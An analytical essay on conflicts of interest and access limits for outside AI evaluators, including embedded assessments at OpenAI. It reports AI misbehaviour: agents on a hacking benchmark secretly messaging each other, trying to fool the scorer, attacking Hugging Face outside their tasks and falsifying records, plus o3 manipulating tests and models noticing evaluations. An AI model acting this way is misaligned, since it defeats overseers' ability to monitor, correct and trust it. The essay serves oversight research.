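Back-checks would also be harder for AI evaluations than for chimney emissions, where an engineer can return a few weeks later, measure the same gas and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second AI evaluator can repeat a test on a public model, but would need the developer's permission to use an unreleased checkpoint. For many questions, such as whether a model would deceive its developer, there is no agreed measure or limit. Developers could still let a second team rerun a random sample of the first team's tests on the same checkpoint, which would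 catch careless scoring but wouldn't resolve the questions that lack an agreed measure or limit.

The Gujarat results are also not evidence that AI evaluators falsify their reports. Under the old system, auditors invented or shaded numbers on a large scale, and nobody has shown anything similar in AI. AI evaluators may also be under pressure to find risks. Many of them depend on donors who worry about catastrophic risk, and a string of reassuring reports could make their work seem less urgent.

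### FrontierMath and OpenAI's o3

The best-known funding dispute in AI evaluation is about FrontierMath, a mathematics test released in November 2024 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the test, and its problems could take specialists hours or days to solve. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch kept nearly all the problems private so that companies couldn't train models on them.

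On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. That same day, Epoch updated its FrontierMath paper to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Earlier versions hadn't mentioned OpenAI. OpenAI's support got wide attention only in January 2025, after a user of the forum LessWrong pointed it out and reported that some of the contributing mathematicians had not known about it.

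Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the problems and most of the solutions. Epoch was withholding the solutions to a set of 50. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's announcement, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was providing money, and had not named the company. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

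A company that promises not to train on a test can still benefit from seeing it. It could compare several versions of a model on the problems and keep the best, or notice which kinds of mathematics come up and buy training data on those. The 50 withheld solutions gave Epoch a partial check, since a model that had learned the other answers should do worse on those 50 problems. But the sample is small. If a model's true score were 25% on both sets, the difference between its results on the 50 problems and the other 250 would have a standard error of nearly 7 points, so a gap of up to about 13 points could easily be chance.

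When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test and the model scored about 10%, 15 points below OpenAI's result. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better software around the model to help it work through a problem, or an older set of 180 problems rather than the 290 that Epoch used. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, which is about four times its standard error with samples of those sizes.

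The models were also different. ARC Prize, which runs a separate reasoning test, said the released o3 was not the version it had tested in December, and an OpenAI employee described the public version as optimised for speed and everyday use. TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI's December results had included a lower score close to Epoch's. The gap therefore doesn't show that OpenAI cheated or trained on the problems. Because someone other than OpenAI ran the test, readers learned that customers could not buy the performance in the headline.

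Epoch AI published a score less than half the one reported by its funder, OpenAI, which makes it unlikely that OpenAI had bought a favourable result. The damage came from secrecy about OpenAI's involvement. Mathematicians contributed work without knowing who would own it, and for weeks readers thought the benchmark was independent of the company with the record score. Epoch AI describes its role as providing trustworthy data without pushing an agenda on AI policy, so an undisclosed funder is especially harmful to it.

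### How evaluators earn their money now

Of the four evaluators in OpenAI's pilots, METR has the strictest funding rule. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier companies. It relies on donations from foundations and individuals. The UK AI Security Institute also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

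Free tokens give the companies less influence over METR than a fee would, since donors could in principle pay for tokens instead. However, donors can't buy access to an unreleased model. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the design of the exercise, including the option for a company to withdraw silently. Even an evaluator that takes no money from companies can therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with them, because it needs their cooperation for future evaluations.

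Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, sets looser limits on its funding but discloses more about it. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* permits money from developers, including fees for evaluations, as long as Transluce discloses it. In 2025 Transluce received nothing directly from developers, but unrestricted personal donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue, and those from OpenAI employees another 6%. Employees who give to an outside evaluator may well want it to be tough on their employer. But much of their wealth is probably in company shares, so a fall in Anthropic's value could shrink Transluce's budget.

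Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, in November 2026. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* rules out payment to Transluce or its staff for the six-week pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but Transluce will be writing its report on the pilot while the details of that assessment are still unsettled.

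Transluce may come to depend less on donations. In a fundraising appeal, it said that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and that it planned to grow this into a sustainable business. It said donations would help it put the public interest first when commercial incentives pointed elsewhere. Its products include Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents do. AI developers are natural customers for such a tool, so Transluce may find it harder to stay as independent of them as it is now.

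Apollo Research takes the opposite view of fees. Its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), argues that evaluators should earn a fair wage, as in other established industries, and says that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay market rates. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Under this policy, OpenAI would normally pay for the six people Apollo is placing there for four months.

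OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) likewise rules out payment that depends on results. The company offers all its outside assessors either direct payment or credits for using its models, and some decline. These rules prevent a company from paying more for a favourable result, but an evaluator on a fixed fee still hopes for the next contract. Gujarat's auditors had a reason to make their reports more favourable even without a bonus for a clean result, because the plants could hire someone else the following year.

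Apollo Research has other sources of income too. It developed tests for deception under a contract with the UK government's institute, and has consulted for AI companies. Its website now promotes Watcher, a product for monitoring AI agents. A company that sells monitoring could gain from finding that models misbehave in ways their developers miss. That may push Apollo towards alarm, while its interest in future work from OpenAI pushes it the other way.

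Apollo has also worked before on the methods it is assessing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI, including a stress test of training meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly working against their developers. Accountants call it a self-review threat when auditors check work they helped to produce. Apollo's record gives some reassurance, because one of the joint studies reported a result that was probably unwelcome to OpenAI. It found that models can increasingly favour the preferences of whatever is grading them over users' instructions.

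Goodfire researches interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and sells a platform for this work. It will use the platform at OpenAI to monitor and debug a training run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The main audience for the findings is OpenAI's own researchers, which supports that view. The article also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If a developer might buy an evaluator, the fee for any single assessment matters far less than the possible sale.

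Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, OpenAI's closest rival owns part of a company that assesses it. Bak-Coleman (2026) points this out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, but notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control. A rival's stake could bias an assessor towards harshness. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology handle a similar problem by letting a panel member with ties to a competing drug's maker join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected.

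Some evaluators set a limit between Apollo's position and METR's. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* caps the research organisation's revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its annual total. At that level, losing a client would hurt FAR.AI, but it would survive. It has turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish. Apollo's and OpenAI's policies give no amounts, so readers can't tell from them how much losing one client would hurt.

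### Staff who move between companies and evaluators

Many staff at evaluators have worked for the companies they now assess. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, came from OpenAI. Joe Benton, formerly at Anthropic, and Josh Engels, formerly at Google DeepMind, joined METR in 2026. Staff also leave evaluators for commercial work. Besiroglu and two colleagues left Epoch in 2025 to start Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI agents and sells these environments to developers.

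Hiring staff from AI developers creates different problems for an evaluator than losing staff to them. Someone who has left a developer may still own its shares, feel loyal to former colleagues or, just as possibly, hold a grudge. Someone who hopes to join a developer has a reason to please it now. The second problem is closer to the Gujarat one, because the developer controls a future reward.

Bak-Coleman gives examples of two people who worked for OpenAI and later helped evaluate its models. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, credits him for work on evaluations and infrastructure. The report's checklist of conflicts doesn't include his recent job at OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and the GPT-4o system card lists him as a contributor. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o,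 among other models. One evaluator in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job.

None of this shows that anyone changed a finding. METR disclosed the job talks on its own website, on a page Bak-Coleman links to, so readers could find out about them. But the checklist in the AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1 only requires evaluators to say whether staff work for the developer while evaluating it, so METR could truthfully answer "no". Scientific journals cover a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Adding past jobs and current job talks to the checklist would take almost no effort.

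### The reply that few others have the expertise

Evaluators can argue that hardly anyone without ties to a developer is able to do the work. Frontier training methods are mostly secret, and people learn them on the job. In 2025, when OpenAI tested how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become after hostile retraining, it asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiment, because the necessary infrastructure and expertise were, it said, uncommon outside the major AI companies.

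This argument is largely right about work on training runs, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in making it. A former employee may know which logs exist, which numbers engineers tend to distrust and when the company's explanation makes no sense. Someone with no ties to the company might accept that explanation. A strict ban on former employees could therefore make evaluators easier to mislead.

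The argument is weaker for other kinds of evaluation. OpenAI used outside specialists to judge whether its models could help a novice with dangerous biology, and their expertise came from their own field. A security professional from a bank could check whether staff respond to alerts. Evaluators can also put former employees on a team without letting them lead the assessment of their old company or write the conclusions. The shortage of experts is a good reason to hire people with ties to AI companies, but it doesn't explain why evaluators would leave those ties out of a report.

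### Shared donors and a shared outlook

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes the broader criticism that wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how readers would react if the companies were oil producers and the evaluators depended on money from oil investors' charities. Passing a donor's money through a non-profit may not remove the donor's influence on the evaluator.

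Some of METR's funding has ties to Anthropic investors. Jaan Tallinn, an early engineer at Skype, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, took part. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances. METR's ban on money from frontier company employees doesn't cover investors. But Tallinn also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, so an investment alone doesn't show what a donor wants.

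Shared connections also affect how much weight readers should give to agreement among evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Many evaluators also share donors and a background in effective altruism. If they make the same assumptions, they may make the same mistakes. If four evaluators' errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their judgements would reduce error only as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones, by the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of evaluators and *ρ* is the correlation. The 0.5 is illustrative, as nobody has measured the real figure.

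Bak-Coleman's argument is about public trust as much as actual influence. It relies on a test from METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. The test is a good one, but METR's staff apply it to themselves.

### Conflict policies, cooling-off and rotation

Most conflict-of-interest policies rely on recusal, or keeping a person off a particular assessment. Apollo recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. Transluce recuses anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse, partner or dependant. That minimum rule does not cover a sibling's shares or a job offer from the developer, but Transluce also requires staff to report potential conflicts and can add scrutiny or recuse them.

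Cooling-off periods deal with job offers more directly. Charnock and colleagues suggest them for embedded assessments, but to protect company secrets, since an evaluator who has seen one developer's methods could take them to a rival. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes cool-off periods among its protocols. To protect independence, a cooling-off period has to stop evaluators from joining the company they just assessed, but one written to protect secrets might stop them only from joining its competitors.

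The United States has had such a rule for financial audits since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. An accounting firm can't audit a listed company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. The employee is free to move, but the firm and the client lose their audit relationship. In AI, a one-year ban on individuals might put good people off a six-week assignment, because there are so few other employers. A less burdensome first step would be for evaluators to leave an assessment as soon as they begin job talks with the company, and for the report to mention it.

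Rotation limits familiarity by replacing people after a fixed time. Under the same Act, the lead partner on an audit must step aside after five years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors are a model for embedded AI evaluators, has normally limited an inspector's stay at one site to seven years. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously, partly because evaluators who know a developer's systems can investigate an incident faster. That familiarity could also gradually make them less critical. An evaluation organisation could keep most of the benefit by replacing its team at a developer a few people at a time, but it would need more qualified staff than most such organisations have now.

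## What invited evaluators are allowed to see

Even an evaluator with no ties to a developer can judge only what the developer lets it examine. Each additional kind of access lets it answer questions it otherwise couldn't.

### Levels of access

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator uses the same website or API as any customer. This shows what ordinary users can get the product to do and how often it refuses, but gives little idea of why. If a model declines to write malicious code, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the skill, it was trained to refuse, or a filter blocked the request.

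Early checkpoints let evaluators test a model before release, while the developer can still change it. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Having both lets an evaluator check whether a worrying result from the early version still holds for the version customers will get.

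Some developers also supply a version without safeguards. They may turn off the filters around the model, or provide a "helpful-only" model trained to follow almost any instruction. Evaluators can then find out how much harm the model could do if someone got past its safeguards or stole it. They can also run the same tasks on the protected version to measure how much difference the safeguards make.

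Raw reasoning is the text a model writes while working through a task. Developers often withhold it from customers. Suppose two models could each delete a file but don't. One writes that its instructions forbid deletion, and the other writes that somebody is probably watching. Their actions are identical, so an evaluator needs the reasoning to tell them apart. Even with the reasoning, an evaluator can be misled, because a model can learn to describe a bad plan in harmless words.

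Evaluators with access to a model's internals can check the reasoning. They can study the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) or train it further to see whether it develops or reveals a skill it hadn't shown before. Developers have good reason to guard this access. Charnock and colleagues warn that attackers who gained it could steal the model, remove its safety controls or plant a hidden weakness.

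Training records help show where a behaviour came from. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, so a badly designed task can teach it to cheat. Evaluators who can sample the tasks can look for such flaws. With checkpoints from throughout training, they can also see when a behaviour appeared. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data automatically for earlier incidents of the same kind. Ideally, it would also like tests of how removing part of the training data changes the model's behaviour.

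Evaluators need access to staff and live systems to find out whether a company's safeguards work from day to day. If a written policy requires someone to review every serious alert within an hour, an evaluator inside the company could set off an alert and time the response, then ask the person on duty how many alerts they usually ignore. Charnock and colleagues recommend combining evidence from systems, staff and documents so that evaluators can check each against the others.

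Developers can grant these kinds of access in any combination. An evaluator might interview engineers and read raw reasoning without being able to run the model, as happened in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

Access also affects how many runs an evaluator can examine, which matters because some of the most harmful behaviour may be very rare. If a behaviour has probability *p* of occurring in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

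1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a model sabotages its task once in 10,000 runs. An evaluator that does 1,000 runs has only a 9.5% chance of seeing this happen. To find how many runs give a 95% chance, we set the formula equal to 0.95 and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

For this model, the answer is about 30,000 runs. An evaluator who sees nothing can use the same formula in reverse to work out what they can conclude.

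| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour | Highest rate still plausible if no run shows it (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | About 1 in 34 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | About 1 in 330 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | About 1 in 3,300 |
| 30,000 | 95.0% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | About 1 in 33,000 |

Finding no sabotage in 1,000 runs is therefore compatible with a sabotage rate 30 times that in the example. Even at the example's rate, a model that customers ran a million times a day would sabotage about 100 tasks daily.

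Evaluators may need more runs than this, because someone also has to recognise the behaviour. If an AI grader reads the transcripts and misses half the cases, the evaluator needs about 60,000 runs. Evaluators can improve their chances by setting up situations that tempt the model, but this shows only that it can misbehave, not how often it does so in ordinary use. Developers' own logs, such as the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, are useful for measuring that rate.

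More runs don't help if the test leaves out whatever causes the behaviour. In the Hugging Face incident, agents misbehaved together after finding a way to communicate. An evaluator that tested one agent at a time could have missed this however many runs it did.

### Short windows, finished models and recognisable tests

Evaluators also need time to learn how a model works best, build tools for it and investigate odd results, so a rushed test tends to make a model look less capable than it is. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. It still caught o3 trying to manipulate tests in its favour, so a short test can find a common problem. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety.

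Until recently, outside evaluators often received only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out three problems with this. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, so the model could do damage before outsiders see it. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which evaluators can't learn about by testing the model alone. And the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better.

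Charnock and colleagues cite research on o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. These figures count only what the model wrote down, so a later version might mention tests less often because it notices fewer of them or because it has stopped writing about them. An evaluator would struggle to tell which from the final checkpoint alone, but with the whole series could see the mentions rise and then fall, and look at what the company changed in between.

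Apollo sells evaluations and had been preparing to work inside AI developers, so it had an interest in arguing that the older kind of test was inadequate. But its argument fits the Hugging Face incident well.

### The Hugging Face incident

The incident began during one of OpenAI's own tests. From 7 July 2026, the company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. Each agent was meant to work alone and break into a target program through one specified flaw. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal system they all used to fetch software.

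METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark's scoring worked so they could fool it. The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, but OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, though the investigators found only small trials of this.

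OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. METR estimates that the prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 5%. An outside evaluator that tested only models due for release would not have received the prototype.

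OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, to investigate. Two people from METR and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at the company at the end of July. They spent six days there over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back when they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps.

The extra visits improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had about 1,300, including those of almost every agent that had used the main message board. To test whether the set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. They also corrected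 an error in their earlier drafts, which had mistaken a leading agent's name for a phase of a project.

The evaluators had the raw reasoning for all these transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the prototype, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers too. They also could not search OpenAI's systems for data and had to ask for each dataset. They relied on OpenAI's word that nobody had edited the transcripts, although they noticed no sign of editing.

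OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators, mostly about what the agents had done and why. The company had disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not look into either. They also agreed to leave aside how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's fixes would work. Readers therefore get a detailed account of one episode but can't judge from it how likely another is.

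The material they did receive was too much for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious. Since the same model had taken part in the attack, METR acknowledged that it couldn't rule out deliberate deception in the analysis.

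METR used about $400,000 of free credits to read transcripts, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reading 30,000 transcripts of the same length would cost about $9 million. Ordinary test runs are much shorter and would cost less to read, but even an evaluator with permission to see everything may need the developer's computing power to analyse it.

### The case for embedded assessments

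The Hugging Face investigation was an early embedded assessment. METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks reviewing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues argued that frontier developers should start hosting such assessments routinely. Their main reason is that much of the risk now comes from how companies use AI internally, to write code, run experiments and train other models. Outsiders could test a copy of these systems built by the developer, but they would struggle to verify that it was accurate, and the real systems change constantly. Evaluators inside the company can examine the real systems and ask follow-up questions. They could also find weaknesses before an incident and, if one still happened, start investigating without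 first negotiating access.

The authors want evaluators to start with three areas:

- whether the company's monitoring catches harmful behaviour by its internal agents, and whether anyone acts on the alerts;
- whether agents can get around the limits on what they may do;
- whether models stay aligned, meaning that they act as their developers intend, throughout training and use.

They knew of no trial of an embedded assessment in the second area. For the third, they give an example of why a developer might need a second opinion. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in one experimental model, even though the model was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

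Developers' most obvious worry is losing secrets. An evaluator in the office may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or see a training method on someone's screen, and can't unlearn it. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods, company laptops and restrictions on taking notes away. With strict enough rules, they argue, evaluators could pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival. Working on site can also be more secure than testing remotely, because attackers might steal a remote evaluator's login details.

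Embedded assessments also carry a legal risk. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI evaluator's notes could end up as evidence in the same way. While the assessments remain voluntary, only companies that agree to them take on this risk, which could discourage the more responsible developers.

For the public, the bigger worry may be that evaluators grow close to their hosts. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff and having others from the evaluator's organisation, who don't work at the developer, periodically review the findings. This would help with personal loyalty, but the organisation would still need to stay on good terms with developers. In its Hugging Face report, METR wrote that the risk of putting developers off future investigations had affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, although it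 stood by its conclusions.

### How to design an embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues break the design into seven choices: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish and where they report serious concerns.

The length of stay involves the clearest trade-off. A fixed period is easy to plan, but evaluators may run out of time just as they find something unexpected. An open-ended stay lets them finish, though they and the company may disagree about when the work is done. The paper favours a continuous presence, as at US nuclear plants, which each have at least two resident inspectors. It also cites meat production, where US law forbids slaughter unless a federal inspector is present. Both kinds of inspector have legal backing, however, whereas an AI company can ask its evaluators to leave.

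If evaluators can't stay permanently, the timing of their visits matters more. A developer that arranges reviews whenever it likes may choose moments when it expects good results. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the company time to tidy up beforehand. Reviews could also follow particular events, such as a big jump in a model's abilities, but often only the developer would know about them. Unannounced visits, which are common in food safety, avoid these problems but would be hard to arrange in AI, because evaluators need security checks, company laptops and someone to show them the systems. Charnock and colleagues would accept regular reviews, with extra ones after major changes, until continuous assessment is possible.

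They recommend that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work. The developer should refuse further requests only for a specific reason, which it should share with the evaluators. They also want legal protection for evaluators who follow the agreed rules. A senior employee should be responsible for responding to the findings, and evaluators should be able to take serious or unresolved concerns to the board and, as a last resort, to a government body. They also propose detailed public reports at least every quarter.

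Qualified evaluators are already scarce, so a permanent team at one developer would leave fewer people to test the others. The paper argues that the benefits substantially outweigh the drawbacks, but its evidence is limited to two short pilots and practice in other industries. Neither pilot tested whether evaluators would remain critical after a year of working at the developer.

### What the chief executives promised and what OpenAI offered

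By the time Charnock and colleagues published their proposal, two chief executives had accepted the general idea. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September, pledging "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

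OpenAI announced its four pilots on 16 November. The table compares them with the two pledges, as described by Charnock and colleagues, Mowshowitz, the evaluators and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A dash means that these sources don't mention the point for that pledge.

| | Duration | Scope | Access | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
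| Amodei's pledge | Ongoing | Whether Anthropic follows its stated safety practices | Company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of internal risk teams | Desks in Anthropic's offices |
| Altman's pledge | – | Internal company systems | "Employee-like" | – |
| Apollo Research | Four months, with six people | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else |
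| Goodfire | Ongoing collaboration | Monitoring and debugging a training run | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings |
| METR | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a test of its monitoring | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not in OpenAI's list of METR's access |
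| Transluce | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | None in its published terms |

The pilots go well beyond API tests of a finished model. Between them, the four organisations will see checkpoints, raw reasoning, model internals and training records. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, and may find failures that the company's tests missed. But each evaluator sees only part of the evidence, so it matters a lot whether OpenAI lets them share their findings. For example, if METR found a strange pattern in the training run, it might need Goodfire's access to the model's internals to explain it.

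The pilots don't match Altman's pledge. Transluce, one of the participants, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more as the work goes on, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but thought the company seemed to be retreating from Altman's stronger pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge.

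Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the Nightingale research group, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. The objection is strong because an evaluator can't request a document without knowing it exists. OpenAI has some reason to withhold Slack, since workplace messages mix safety matters with personal information and business plans. But it could still open the channels where staff discuss safety incidents, which would give evaluators much of the benefit.

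OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That claim is fair compared with earlier outside testing, but Altman's comparison was with employees.

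A more specific dispute began in early December over what Apollo could examine. Apollo had announced that it would examine training, evaluations and internal use. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

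The disagreement may be partly about timing, since OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two phases and listed specific access for the first. If Meinke is right, though, Apollo can't answer most of the questions it set out to study. It could check whether one stage of training rewarded a model for working against its developer, but not whether models had done so while OpenAI's staff were using them. The public knows about the dispute partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

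### Whether staff feel free to talk

OpenAI's staff already had reason to be careful about what they told evaluators. On 9 October, about five weeks before it announced the pilots, the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that an internal investigation found the researchers had broken policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

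The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can want its staff to talk to METR and still object if someone shares material that the agreement with METR doesn't cover. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge whether OpenAI applied its rules fairly. Whoever was right, an engineer who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs may decide it is safer to give an evaluator a short answer, or to avoid the meeting.

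Being on an approved list may reassure employees after the dismissals, because they know they have permission to talk. But the company also knows who they are, and anyone not on the list who wants to raise a concern cannot get far before OpenAI finds out about the conversation. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions elsewhere, and suggest that agreements explicitly preserve whistleblowing rights. OpenAI could also tell all its staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators, and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

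## Who decides what an outside evaluator may publish

An evaluator doesn't need permission to publish results about a model that anyone can use. But most evaluations of frontier models depend on help from the developer. METR lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. A developer can offer early access to models, private data and time with its staff. In return, it usually gets some control over what the evaluator publishes.

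### What the contracts control

Developers often get to read a report before it comes out, sometimes only as a courtesy. METR sent the companies in its *Frontier Risk Report* a draft one week before it planned to publish, and made clear that it was giving them notice rather than asking for approval. It then made small edits for accuracy in response to their comments.

In other cases, the developer can stop publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes in wording and method. That is reassuring about this review, but if Anthropic had vetoed it, readers would probably never have known it existed.

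Even without a veto, a developer's comments can gradually soften an evaluator's report. METR made such changes visible when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic was going to revise the risk report, so METR (2026) published one review of the original and another of the expected revision, with an appendix on the differences. It recommended the first to readers, which showed the criticism before Anthropic had responded.

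A redaction right lets the developer remove particular information. Under the terms that Transluce disclosed in November 2026, OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", but Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, including anything that is merely embarrassing.

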